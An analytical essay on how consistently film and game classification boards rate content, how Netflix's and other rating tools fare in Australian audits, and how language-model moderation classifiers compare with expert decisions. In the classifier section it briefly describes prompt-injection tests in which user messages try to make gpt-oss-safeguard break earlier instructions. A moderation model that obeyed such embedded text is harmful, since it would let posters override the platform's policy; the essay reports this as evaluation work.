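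All four online videos produced split votes. On a three-member board, one different appointment could have reversed any of those decisions, so it would be a mistake to grade software as though each video had a single correct answer. These cases are better used to check whether the software reports low confidence when the experts disagree.

### Disputes that went further

Reviews can also make a rating stricter when the applicant wants that. In 2001 the Classification Board gave R 18+ to *Baise-moi*, a French film that combines unsimulated sex with rape and murder. Cinemas were already showing it in 2002 when the federal Attorney-General asked for a review, and the Review Board banned it on 10 May. For *9 Songs*, a 2004 British film with real sex but no violence, the Classification Board chose X 18+, which would have kept it out of cinemas, but the Review Board lowered the rating to R 18+.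 South Australia used its own powers to restore the X 18+ rating within the state.

A similar dispute in Britain concerned *Manhunt 2*, a game in which the player stalks and kills people. The BBFC refused to classify it in June 2007 and refused a toned-down version in October. In December the Video Appeals Committee, an independent tribunal, allowed the publisher's appeal by four votes to three. The BBFC went to the High Court, which quashed the decision in January 2008 because the committee had misread the legal test of harm. The committee heard the case again under the corrected test and in March reached the same conclusion, again by four votes to three, so the BBFC had to issue an 18 certificate. Since correcting the test did not change the split, the members evidently disagreed about the game rather than the law.

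New Zealand's authorities repeatedly changed their position on *Into the River*, a prize-winning novel for teenagers that includes sex and drug use. The Classification Office first gave it an M label, which sets no legal age limit. In December 2013 the Film and Literature Board of Review restricted it to readers aged 14 and over. The office removed the age limit in August 2015. In September the review board's president temporarily banned all supply of the book while the board considered a new challenge, and in October a majority of the board lifted every restriction.

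As with the Australian videos, the dispute in these cases is usually at the top of the scale, where the choice is between adults-only and a ban, or at the point where advice turns into a legal restriction. People contest those boundaries because the consequences are large. The disputes alone don't show that boards are less consistent there than between G and PG, because people rarely challenge a G rating.

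### The same film in different countries

Film boards in different places have long disagreed. Before the United States had a national rating system, several states and cities ran their own censorship boards. Ohio and Kansas banned *The Birth of a Nation*, D. W. Griffith's 1915 film glorifying the Ku Klux Klan, while audiences in New York watched it for months. Kansas lifted its ban in 1923.

Disagreement between countries is weaker evidence of inconsistency than disagreement within one. If Australia has stricter rules about drugs than Britain and each applies its own rules faithfully, their ratings will differ even though neither has made a mistake. Bush wrote in the 2024–25 report that Australia has traditionally controlled video games more strictly than many comparable countries. For example, its guidelines ban rewarding drug use, and any competent panel would have to apply that rule.

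Which country is stricter can vary from film to film. Britain restricts *Rocketman* to people aged 15 and over, while Australia's final rating, M, restricts nobody. But Australia admits only adults to the 2019 version of *Hellboy*, while Britain admits 15-year-olds. This may be because Australia is stricter about gore and Britain about sex and drugs, though two films are too few to establish that.

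*Rocketman* also shows how the two kinds of disagreement can be confused. The Classification Board's original rating was MA 15+, much closer to the British one. A researcher who compared the countries' final ratings would record a national difference, when the decisive disagreement was between two boards in Australia. Separating them would require several panels from each country to rate the same films. The variation among panels from one country would measure inconsistency, and any remaining difference between the countries' averages would measure the difference in standards.

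A tool that uses one questionnaire to rate games for many territories may be working as intended when it gives a game different ratings in Australia and Germany. Pooling every country's decisions into one set of training labels would teach a model a standard that no country has adopted.

### Standards that change over time

In 1976, Australia banned *Salò*, Pier Paolo Pasolini's 1975 film about fascist officials who torture teenagers. It allowed the film in 1993, banned it again in 1998 and refused it again in 2008. In 2010, the distributor submitted a disc with several hours of additional material about the film, and the Classification Board passed it at R 18+ because it thought the additions gave viewers context. A minister asked for a review, and the Review Board confirmed the rating by majority.

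A steady change in public attitudes can't explain why a film that was legal in 1993 was illegal in 1998, though it would explain a single move from banned to permitted. Changes in the law, the guidelines and the board's membership may all have contributed, and the 2010 panel was, strictly speaking, rating a different product. These differences make the case a poor measure of drift, but it shows that an old decision may not reflect the current standard.

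Some drift is deliberate, because Australian law requires the boards to apply the standards that reasonable adults generally accept, and those standards change. A board that rated a film in 2026 exactly as it would have in 1996 would be consistent, but it would not be following its instructions. The 2023–24 report describes how the Classification Board revised its benchmarks, which indicate what counts as mild, moderate or strong for each of the six elements, and committed to revising them every year.

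Staff turnover may cause unintended drift. Seven members of the Classification Board reached the legal limit on their service in 2022–23, and five more people left the following year, including the director. That is a large loss for a board that had 13 members in 2024, six of them temporary. The board responded with a new training programme and peer mentoring. To test whether the new members rated films as the old ones had, the board could have given them a few dozen older titles without the original ratings.

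In the best-known study of ratings drift, *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, Thompson and Yokota (2004) compared the official US ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with content scores from review services for parents. They concluded that films with a given rating had come to contain more violence, sex or swearing, a change they called "ratings creep".

The finding is plausible, but it depends on the review services having scored films consistently for a decade, and their reviewers were as susceptible to drift as the official raters. The average amount of mature content in PG-13 films can also rise while the limit stays the same, if film-makers learn where the limit is and work closer to it. If American parents grew more tolerant over those years, the raters were right to follow them, since CARA asks raters to predict what most parents would choose, but the change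 would still count as creep in the study. To isolate a change in the raters, today's panel would have to rate the films of 1992 so that its ratings could be compared with the originals.

Drift in a board's standards makes it harder to choose training data for a classifier. A model trained on 20 years of decisions learns an average of several standards, and that average is probably out of date. Training only on recent decisions avoids this but leaves few examples of the rarest ratings, which are also the most consequential.

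### Whether parents agree with the boards

A board can be consistent and still apply a standard that the public doesn't share. In *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, Walsh and Gentile (2001) asked parents to judge American films, programmes and games and compared their answers with the official ratings. When the industry had rated something unsuitable for children, the parents agreed. They disagreed much more often about products rated suitable, especially those aimed at teenagers, mainly because of violence.

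That pattern matters for anyone who uses official ratings as the correct answers in a test, because a classifier that matched them exactly would be just as lenient, at least in those parents' view. But the study is now 25 years old and covers ratings from American industry bodies, so it is weak evidence about a statutory board in another country.

Complaints are more recent but much less reliable evidence. In 2021–22 the Australian Classification Board received 444 complaints about computer games, 369 of them about *RimWorld*, and 46 about films. Five people complained to the Review Board that its PG for *Ghostbusters: Afterlife* was too low. Complaints come from a few people who feel strongly, and a well-organised group of players can outnumber parents who don't know they can complain. A random survey of parents who had just watched a film would be far more informative.

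### Agreement on ordinary films

None of this shows how often two panels of the same board would agree on a randomly chosen film. The Australian Classification Board's annual report for 2024–25 has tables for its checks on rating tools and accredited classifiers, but none for repeat decisions on films it classified itself. Its decision reports record minority opinions, which could be counted in a random sample, but the count would understate disagreement because it would miss members who changed their minds during the discussion. The BBFC's *Statutory Classifiers Minutes* describe monthly meetings at which the most senior officers discuss individual ratings. These meetings probably make the published ratings more consistent, but they also make the original disagreement harder to see.

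A few works have received more than one decision from the same body. The Classification Review Board considered *Gender Queer*, an illustrated memoir, in 2023 and again in 2025, after the Federal Court sent the case back. According to the Board, the second panel was unanimous and gave the book the same classification as before. The second panel knew the first result, though, so the agreement is weak evidence about what two independent panels would do.

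The Netflix pilot discussed in the previous section gives a rough lower limit on how often two panels of the same board would agree. The tool and the board agreed on 92% of 127 randomly chosen titles, so the probability that a panel would choose the tool's rating averages about 0.92 across titles. For each title, the probability that two separate panels would both choose the tool's rating is the square of that title's probability. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the two panels should agree on at least 0.92², or about 85%, of titles. They might also agree on a rating different from the tool's, which can only raise the figure. Agreement could be as high as 100%, if the board is perfectly consistent and the tool is wrong about the other 8%.

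The board's agreement with itself on ordinary streaming titles is therefore probably between 85% and 100%. The sample was small, and if the tool's true rate of agreement were 86%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the lower limit would fall from 85% to 74%. The calculation assumes that the panels decide independently and that the tool's rating did not influence the people who checked it. If it did, the true limit is lower.

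Even so, the range suggests that boards are much more reliable on ordinary titles than the famous disputes imply, though a second panel might do either better or worse than the tool's 92%. The board could narrow the range by having each member write down a provisional rating before the discussion. It would then have a measure of its own agreement on every title it classifies, without watching anything twice.

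## Rating tools checked by the boards they imitate

The 92% agreement between Netflix's rating tool and the Australian board comes from an official pilot that ran from December 2016 to May 2018. Netflix had sent its original programmes to the board since arriving in Australia in 2015, and it built the tool so that it could rate them itself. Before giving permanent approval, the government wanted evidence that the tool's decisions would be "broadly consistent" with the board's. The board has since checked the tool several times, along with three others, and the later results are less favourable.

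### How the pilot worked

Until October 2017, government staff audited 119 titles to find faults in the tool. They chose 90 deliberately, mostly to test changes that Netflix had just made, and 29 at random. Netflix adjusted the tool in response, and the staff picked further titles from the batches that the newest version had rated. According to Australian Classification, the board changed 33 of the 119 ratings, or 28%. In the evaluation that followed, it changed 10 of 127, or 8%. Some of that improvement was probably real, but the staff had picked most of the first group to probe for weaknesses, so that group would probably have produced more changes even if the tool had stayed the same.

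The evaluation, which used only randomly selected titles, produced the 92% agreement. Of the 127 ratings, 117 matched, five were one step too high and five were one step too low. The official score was 118, or 93%, because it used a definition of "broadly consistent" agreed by the department and Netflix. That definition accepted borderline over-ratings, but it also required the consumer advice to come from an agreed list and describe something actually in the film. All five of the higher ratings passed, while four of the 117 matching ratings failed because of their advice.

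Although it is presented as a measure of agreement, the definition accepts over-ratings but not under-ratings, which is a judgement about which mistakes matter most. The pilot report describes a borderline case as one in which the arguments for the higher and lower ratings are equally valid, which would make the lower rating just as defensible.

One of the five titles that the tool rated higher than the board did was the first part of the Spanish series *La casa de papel* (*Money Heist*). The tool rated it R 18+ and the board rated it MA 15+. The department counted all five of the tool's ratings as consistent, but the board replaced them in the national database.

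### Weaknesses in the design

Trained staff from the department watched each film and recommended a rating. The board received their report, could watch the film itself, and then decided whether the tool's rating matched its own. The board almost certainly knew the tool's rating, because it had to make this comparison and the rating was already public on Netflix and in the national database. When a film could reasonably fit more than one rating, people who know the proposed one will probably tend to accept it. That would have inflated the agreement by an unknown amount.

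No second panel rated the same films, so the pilot can't show whether 92% is better or worse than a group of people would have managed.

The department had the material for a better test. Netflix's tool was supposed to skip films that the board had already classified, but it rated 51 of them by mistake. The board had rated those films without knowing what the tool would decide. Comparing the 51 pairs of ratings would have taken very little work, although the films weren't a random sample and Netflix may have known some of the board's ratings. The pilot report treats the overlap only as a fault for Netflix to fix.

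The pilot was also meant to measure whether the tool could refuse classification to material that the board would ban. This was reported as a success because the tool had not approved any such material during the evaluation. But Netflix had told the department that it doesn't stream such material, so the tool never had to recognise any.

### The second random sample

The department drew another random sample from the 2,027 decisions that the tool made in 2018. It picked 68 titles and dropped two that the board had already classified. This time the board watched every title itself. The results are in Australian Classification's *Monitoring program for the Netflix Classification Tool 2018–19* (2019), which also lists each pair of ratings, so it is possible to calculate kappa:

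| | Pilot evaluation (127 titles) | 2018 decisions (66 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 117 (92%) | 49 (74%) |
| Tool one step higher | 5 (4%) | 13 (20%) |
| Tool one step lower | 5 (4%) | 4 (6%) |
| "Broadly consistent" | 118 (93%) | 59 (89%) |
| Kappa (unweighted) | 0.89 | 0.58 |

The department noted the fall from 93% to 89% and suggested that the smaller sample might explain it. That is a reasonable explanation for that fall, since a gap of that size would appear by chance about four times in ten even if nothing had changed. But the department did not discuss the fall in exact agreement from 92% to 74%, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The official measure barely moved because nearly all of the deterioration was over-rating, which it does not count as an error.

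The fall may have several causes. The board may have been more willing to disagree after watching the titles than after reading staff reports. Netflix may have adjusted the tool, and it had a reason to make it stricter, since a rating could pass if it was one step too high but not if it was one step too low. The titles were also different. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but if the board disagreed more because it watched the titles, the pilot's 92% was too high.

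It would also weaken the previous section's estimate that two panels of the board would agree on at least 85% of ordinary titles. The same calculation with 74% gives a lower limit of only 55%. The board may still be much more consistent than that, but the tool's results would no longer be good evidence that it is.

Across the two audits, the tool over-rated 18 titles, and the department did not fail any of them because the rating wasn't "borderline". In the 2018 sample, 12 of the 13 over-rated titles passed, and the other failed because its advice warned of violence that the film didn't contain. Some of the 18 don't look borderline. The tool rated part of the documentary series *Follow This* MA 15+ for strong drug use and strong coarse language, but the board rated it M for "mature themes" and mentioned neither drugs nor language.

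Some of the errors have an obvious pattern. The tool attached the phrase "Predatory Animal Behaviour" to three titles in the sample and rated all three one step too high. One was a David Attenborough nature series, which the tool rated PG and the board rated G. Netflix could probably correct this bias by changing one rule.

Other errors would be harder to fix that way. For three titles, the tool's advice mentioned violence or drug references that the board could not find. The tool probably received inaccurate descriptions of these films, which better rules can't correct.

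Under-rating was less common but more serious. The board rated nine of the 66 titles MA 15+, and the tool had rated three of those nine M, which would have removed their legal age restriction. Nine titles are too few to estimate reliably how often the tool under-rates MA 15+ titles.

### Disagreements about wording

Most of the board's changes to the tool's decisions did not affect the rating. Over the whole pilot, the board audited 252 titles and changed 147 decisions, but 104 of those changes concerned only the consumer advice. In the 2018 sample, the board revoked 53 of 66 decisions, 36 of them for the advice alone. It therefore revoked 46 of the 66 decisions even though they were "broadly consistent" with its own.

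Many of these differences were trivial. For the film *Interrogation*, the tool produced "Strong themes Strong violence Strong blood and gore Strong coarse language". The board changed this to "Strong violence, themes and coarse language", because it mentions blood and gore separately only when that is the overwhelming type of violence. The department thought the tool's longer version was useful to viewers, and it seems unlikely to mislead anyone.

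Other differences could affect a parent's choice. The tool's advice for the film *Been So Long* mentioned sex scenes and coarse language, but not the drug use that the board's advice also included.

The board wasn't consistent about which wording to correct. The tool gave *Papa the Great* and *Dukhtar* the same rating, M, and the same advice, "Violence Mature Themes". The board preferred "Mature themes and violence" for both films, but revoked only the decision on *Dukhtar*. Neither outcome harmed viewers, but the number of revocations is a poor measure of a tool's quality if the board treats identical cases differently.

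Netflix has since improved the punctuation. Australian Classification's *Latest classification decisions* includes an M rating that the tool issued in June 2026 with commas between the items. But it still lists six kinds of content, while the Australian Classification Board generally names only those that determined the rating. In May 2026 the board wrote that it had recently simplified its list of advice terms, removed genre themes and given more prominence to subjects such as suicide and self-harm, so even a tool that reproduced the old list perfectly would now produce outdated advice.

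### Targeted checks in 2024–25

Australia now has four approved tools. Netflix and Amazon each use their own, Spherex rates films for its clients, and the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) tool rates online and mobile games. Companies can also have film and game ratings issued by accredited classifiers, people who have completed the government's training and passed an exam. The Classification Board and Classification Review Board's *Annual Reports 2024–25* (2025) show how many decisions from each source the board or its delegates checked, and how many they revoked. The last column counts only the revocations that changed a rating:

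| Source of the decision | Decisions | Checked | Revoked | Rating changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix tool | 2,237 | 46 | 32 (70%) | 10 (22%) |
| Spherex tool | 1,110 | 19 | 11 (58%) | 4 (21%) |
| Amazon tool | 3,907 | 22 | 7 (32%) | 5 (23%) |
| IARC tool | 394,619 | 4,621 | 3,841 (83%) | 2,192 (47%) |
| Accredited classifiers | 2,958 | 79 | 49 (62%) | 27 (34%) |

The percentages are shares of the decisions checked. For the accredited classifiers and the three film tools, the table includes only the board's "thorough" checks. Australian Classification's *Annual reports* page lists a report for 2025–26, so these figures are no longer the newest.

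The board changed between 21% and 23% of the ratings it checked from each of the three film tools. The tools differed mainly in how often the board objected to their advice, which is why total revocations make Amazon's tool look more than twice as good as Netflix's.

The annual report also gives two different tests for revocation over advice. In one place it says the board can act when the advice is "misleading, incorrect or grossly inadequate", and in another when the board would have given different advice. The second test would produce many more revocations.

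### Why these are not error rates

The board thoroughly checks decisions that seem wrong, that have attracted complaints or media attention, or whose advice mentions content of concern to the community. Because this selection isn't random, the share of checked decisions that it revokes depends on how well it picks suspicious titles as well as on how often the tool is wrong.

Suppose two tools each misrate 100 of 1,000 titles. The board checks 20 of the first tool's titles that drew complaints and finds ten errors, so it revokes 50% of the ratings it checked. It checks 50 of the second tool's titles on weaker grounds and also finds ten errors, so it revokes 20%. The first tool appears far worse even though both are equally accurate.

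In the 2024–25 checks, the board found ten wrong ratings among the 2,237 that Netflix's tool issued, so the error rate was at least 0.4%. It would be higher if the checks missed any mistakes. If the board would still disagree with 26% of the tool's ratings, as it did in the random sample from 2018, about 580 would be wrong. The checks can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Nobody can correct for the targeting either, because the strength of its effect is unknown. The annual report says that targeting IARC decisions leads to a higher rate of changes than random selection would. That is very likely, since the checkers look for first-person shooters, gore and simulated gambling. But when the board checked 11 targeted Netflix titles from 2018, it changed the ratings of three, or 27%, almost the same share as in the random sample. With only 11 titles, that could easily be a coincidence.

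Comparisons between years are also unreliable. Checkers revoked 73% of the IARC decisions they examined in 2023–24 and 83% the year after. Game developers may have answered the questionnaire less accurately, or the checkers may have become better at finding mistakes. The minimum ratings for gambling-like content were also new in the second year, so developers had more rules they could misapply.

When the checkers changed an IARC rating, they raised it 86% of the time. Developers describe their own games and may prefer a lower rating, which could explain this, but checks that concentrate on violent and gambling games would find mostly under-rating anyway. With Netflix, eight of the ten changes lowered the rating. Checks prompted by complaints and worrying content should tend to find ratings that are too low, so this suggests that Netflix's tool still tends to be too strict, as it did in 2018.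 The board raised four of the five Amazon ratings it changed, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### People and tools under the same checks

The accredited classifiers are the closest human comparison in these figures, because they apply the same guidelines as the film tools and the same board checks both. The board changed 34% of the human ratings it examined thoroughly and about 22% of those from the film tools, but these checks don't show that software now rates films better than trained people do.

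The board gave all 2,958 of the human classifiers' decisions a general check before choosing 79 for a closer look. If it screened the tools' output less completely, its closer checks of the human classifiers' decisions would have concentrated on more obvious mistakes. The human classifiers may also have rated different kinds of titles. The figures don't show that people are better either. The 27 wrong ratings are 0.9% of the human classifiers' decisions, compared with 0.1% for Amazon's tool, but the board looked closely at nearly 3% of their decisions and only about 0.6% of the tool's.

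The board could settle much of this with a random sample of perhaps 130 titles from each source. It could remove the existing ratings and advice and have one panel rate all the titles without knowing which ones software had rated. A second panel could rate some of the same titles to show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the board's own panels.

Such a test would take time but would be possible. At the board's limit of 300 minutes of viewing a day, one member could watch 130 films of 100 minutes each in about 43 working days. Whole television series would take much longer, so the board might have to sample episodes. The board made 57% fewer classification decisions of its own in 2024–25 than in the previous year, though its temporary members also worked far fewer days. The Classification Board (2025) notes that tool owners reimburse the cost of its checks and accredited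 classifiers do not, so funding is less of an obstacle to checking tools than to checking accredited classifiers.

More detailed output from the tools would also help. The board records an impact level for each of the six elements, but according to its May 2026 submission, the tools and the accredited classifiers don't. If they did, an auditor could see whether a tool had misjudged the violence or the swearing, even when the final rating was right.

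The Classification Board plans to refine its monitoring of industry decisions and to review, with the government, how it monitors the IARC tool, according to its *2026/27 Corporate Plan on a Page*. It is unclear from the plan whether random audits will return. The board supports wider use of tools in principle, with adequate checks, but opposes making self-classification the default. It wants companies to remain free to choose between a tool, an accredited person and the board itself.

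### Britain's two approaches

For HBO Max's British launch in March 2026, Britain's film board, the BBFC, used its AI tool only to flag content, and its officers decided the ratings. For the Australian launch, Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns the service, relied on accredited human classifiers instead. They rated 1,603 titles, and the company reused many ratings that television broadcasters had already given. Australian law treats those broadcast ratings as if Australia's Classification Board had made them, and the board cannot revoke them.

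When a tool only flags scenes, missing a scene is much worse than flagging one wrongly. A false flag wastes a little of an officer's time, but a missed scene may lead to a rating that is too low, and nobody will notice if the officer relies on the flags instead of watching the whole film. Agreement between the flags and the final ratings would be weak evidence that the tool works, because the officers had seen the flags before they decided. A better test would have other officers watch a random sample of films in full, without the flags, and compare their ratings with the published ones.

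The BBFC's other approach is much closer to Australia's approved tools. Under its self-rating partnerships, a streaming service produces the BBFC ratings for its own catalogue. Netflix had done this for five years by 2025, and Prime Video moved to the same arrangement that year after a pilot that the BBFC called successful. A pilot's result can depend heavily on what counts as a pass. In Australia's pilot, the score for the same 127 titles was 92% if a pass meant the same rating, 93% if it meant a "broadly consistent" decision, and 96% if it meant a rating that was the same or one step higher. Outsiders can judge a claim of success only if the board publishes the pairs of ratings, as Australia did.

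Both boards are becoming auditors as well as raters. The BBFC has offered to take on a formal auditing role for online pornography, as an independent review recommended, and the Australian board expects to spend more of its time setting standards and checking industry decisions. This makes good audits more important, but it may make them harder to do. Every test of a rating tool assumes that the board can say what the right rating is, and members learn to do that by rating films. If they rate fewer ordinary films and see mostly disputed or suspicious ones, they may gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary M film looks like.

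## Language-model classifiers compared with expert decisions

A language-model classifier applies a policy written in ordinary sentences to the material itself, or to whatever part of it the operator can supply, whereas a rating tool applies rules to someone else's description of a film or game. The classifier can therefore attempt judgements that are hard to put in a questionnaire, such as whether a post repeats an insult in order to condemn it. Direct tests of these classifiers against expert boards are rare. The two closest tests, on Oversight Board rulings and national film ratings, produced some high scores, but in both the models may have been trained on some of the answers.

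### From policy to label

A large language model predicts text piece by piece, and at each point it gives every possible next piece a probability. A classifier turns those predictions into a decision in a few steps:

1. The operator writes a policy, which defines the forbidden content and may add exceptions and examples.
2. The software puts the policy and the item into the model's input and marks which is which, so that the model treats the item as something to judge and not as instructions.
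3. Some models write out their reasoning.
4. The model produces a label, such as "violation" or "safe", and sometimes a category such as "hate".
5. The software turns the label, or the probability behind it, into an action, such as removing a post or sending it to a person.

The second step can fail because a model, unlike a film board, may mistake text in a post for an instruction. OpenAI ran a chat test of its gpt-oss-safeguard model with user messages meant to make it break an earlier instruction. The larger version resisted 73% of the time, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

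Google's ShieldGemma answers whether an item breaks a policy, and the software calculates a score by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*). If "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "No" has 0.10, the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the item counts as a violation. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could raise the threshold to 0.8, and the item would no longer count as one.

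A classifier's scores are "calibrated" if they match how often items really break the policy. For example, three quarters of the items scored 0.75 should be violations. An operator can check this only by comparing the scores with decisions that people have already made. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested a classifier called Jev. Its confidence values were not consistently calibrated, but in several settings they were useful for choosing which cases to send to a human reviewer.

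Language-model classifiers don't always explain their decisions. ShieldGemma gives no explanation, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before the verdict. OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include invented material and language that doesn't reflect the policy.

### Fixed lists of harms and policies supplied by the operator

Meta trained its Llama Guard models on a fixed list of harms. Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, which come from a standard that companies, academics and civil-society groups wrote together. It returns a "safe" or "unsafe" flag with a category. Chance and Chang class it as a system whose operator can't change its decisions by rewording the policy. Fixed categories suit a company that wants to block the usual dangers in a chatbot, but they are no use to a board whose standard distinguishes a "moderate" impact from a "strong" one.

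OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, to apply whatever policy the operator supplies. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) named this approach. An operator could paste in the Australian guidelines one day and the British ones the next. Mozilla.ai's version, documented on its *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, adds an instruction to end the response with either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", but an operator could ask for G, PG or M instead.

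Despite this flexibility, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard can still do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples. The model is also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI first uses smaller classifiers to choose which content a similar internal model should check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model where the subject is nuanced, examples are scarce and speed matters less than quality. Age rating fits this description fairly well, since a board has days to decide and few examples of its rarest ratings.

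Several other systems were in use or under test in late 2026. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces Llama Guard 4's list of categories. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) cites Granite Guardian, from IBM, and SingGuard, which handles both text and images and adapts to the operator's policy. Jev and a rival, Laya, accept rules in ordinary language but return only a choice, a probability or a score. Operators can also give a policy to a general-purpose model. Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that many platforms relied on, is being phased out.

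Putting the policy in the prompt worked only moderately well at first. In *Watch Your Language* (2023), language models that applied the rules of many Reddit communities reached a median accuracy of 64%. By October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla had found that Jev matched or beat specialised or previously published systems on several tests, including some based on written policies.

The models also received precedents. For each new post, software found the five most similar posts that already had a decision and showed them to the model with their outcomes. This helped Jev identify the exact rule a post broke, even when the list of possible answers stayed the same. Precedents often changed how frequently Laya flagged posts without making it better at telling good posts from bad. They might also tie a classifier to past decisions more closely than a board would want. Australia's Review Board gave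 its own earlier decisions little weight when it upheld the ban on the Bondi video.

Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that rules in a prompt cannot completely govern a model's behaviour. Keydar, Mor and colleagues describe a gap between Facebook's increasingly rule-based hate speech policy and the way its AI enforces it. Part of the difficulty is that even a careful reader can apply the same sentence of a policy in two ways.

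### A slur quoted to condemn it

Suppose somebody posts this, with the slur spelled out: "A man on the bus called my sister a [slur] this morning and nobody said a word. Don't tell me it doesn't happen here."

ShieldGemma's hate speech policy forbids content that targets people for their identity, lists racial slurs as an example, and allows positive references to a protected group. Read literally, the policy forbids the post because it contains a slur and isn't a positive reference, which is the only exception. If the policy is read according to its purpose, slurs are listed because people use them to target others. The woman's brother or sister is complaining about a man who did that and isn't targeting anyone, so the post can stay.

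Both readings are reasonable, but the wording of Llama Guard 3's hate category, which covers content that "demeans or dehumanizes people", favours the second. The same post could therefore stay up on one platform and be removed from another because their policies differ by a few words or because they use different models. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that models differ on hate speech in general.

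The policy's author could add an exception for slurs quoted to report or condemn abuse. That would settle the bus post, but the exception could also cover this one: "My grandfather always called them [slur]. Terrible word, of course. He was never wrong about people, though." The post quotes a slur and condemns it, but its last sentence endorses the grandfather's prejudice. A moderator might look at the writer's other posts, which the classifier may not have.

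Suppose the model first gave the bus post a score of 0.62 and the grandfather post 0.58, so a threshold of 0.5 removed both. With the extra sentence, the scores fall to 0.44 and 0.47. The exception therefore keeps the honest post up, but it keeps the hateful one up too.

Chance and Chang saw something similar when they added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy to allow reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hateful ones. They conclude that the model simply became more lenient. That seems slightly too harsh, because scores fell about twice as far for the posts the new sentence was meant to protect. But some hateful posts would also have fallen below the threshold.

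The full audit covered 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the community concerned. Agreement between the models and the majority label, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every model scored below zero, which is worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two models did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

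The comparison was unfair to some of the software. Llama Guard 3 can't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted any "unsafe" flag as "derogatory". They did the same with WildGuard, which was designed to screen requests to chatbots. It flagged every reclaimed post. The general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old by November 2026. The audit is good evidence that platforms shouldn't have relied on those systems for this task, but weak evidence about the best current models.

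The labellers had another advantage, which was that they were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. The decision often depends on this fact, and a platform can't easily check it.

### Predicting the Oversight Board's rulings

Meta's Oversight Board specialises in hard moderation cases. In *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, Suzor and Nelson (2024) tested whether a language model would reach the same decisions as the Board. They chose its hate speech rulings because these are some of the hardest cases in moderation and the Board publishes long explanations of them.

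Suzor and Nelson gave GPT-4 Meta's hate speech policy and a description of each post. A chain of prompts broke the policy into small steps and asked the model to reason through them. When the model's answer differed from the Oversight Board's, the researchers revised the prompts and sometimes added the failed answer as an example. They report on the project's website that the system approximated the Board's result in 13 of the 15 hate speech decisions released up to late 2023.

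The score is 87%, but with only 15 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%. There are also several reasons to think the score is too high.

Suzor and Nelson developed the prompts on the same cases that they used to measure success. A method adjusted until it gets most of 15 known answers right will probably do worse on new cases. They acknowledge this, calling the work exploratory and their evaluation mainly qualitative.

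The Board had also already done some of the work of deciding which details matter, which is a large part of judging a difficult post. The original posts weren't available, so the researchers worked from the Board's published summaries and tried to remove its interpretation. They acknowledge that this wasn't always possible, because some summaries describe only the parts of a post that the Board considered important. In at least one case, they used a separate ChatGPT prompt to turn the Board's description of a video into an invented transcript.

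The rulings may also have been in the models' training data, since the Board publishes its decisions online and news sites report them. The test did not check whether GPT-4 could recall them. A model trained on a ruling could reproduce its outcome and reasons without being able to decide a new case.

The score isn't corrected for chance either. If the Board found violations in most of the 15 cases, a program that labeled every case a violation would also have scored well.

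The project later tried four newer models, again on Oversight Board cases:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 88% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| "Mix of 8 experts" | 78% | 80% | 82% | 79% |

The first method's prompt contained no worked examples, which removes one source of help. But these models came out in 2024, so their training data is even more likely to include the rulings. The more elaborate method improved three models but made the best one worse. The website doesn't give the number of cases used to calculate these percentages, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

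The researchers still had trouble with a few rulings, and for at least one, they were not fully confident that the Board had decided correctly. Suzor is himself a member of the Board, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) notes. He and Nelson say they want to learn from the Board's decisions and apply its standards to new cases, not replace its deliberation.

Researchers could easily design a better test. They could fix the model and the prompts, wait for the Board to announce new cases, and record the model's answers before the rulings came out. After a year or two, they would have a small sample of rulings that the model could not have seen in training. Court decisions could serve the same purpose. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) drew easy and hard scenarios from German case law, though it used them to study how AI can help people report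 illegal posts.

### Predicting film ratings from dialogue

Film boards have made far more decisions than the Oversight Board. For *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) collected subtitles for 1,012 films with ratings from ten countries. They gave nine language models a film's complete dialogue, without its title, and asked for its rating in each country. The published percentages imply that the scores come from about 200 of the films. Each score is an average over subtitles in six languages.

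| Country | Always guessing the commonest rating | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 91% | 87% | 72% |
| United Kingdom | 47% | 89% | 77% | 65% |
| Australia | 43% | 89% | 76% | 65% |
| Germany | 46% | 81% | 54% | 54% |
| Brazil | 31% | 69% | 56% | 47% |
| France | 72% | 74% | 51% | 32% |

Gemini's 89% for Australia is a strong result, between the 92% and 74% from random audits of Netflix's rating tool. The titles were different, so these figures don't show which system is better.

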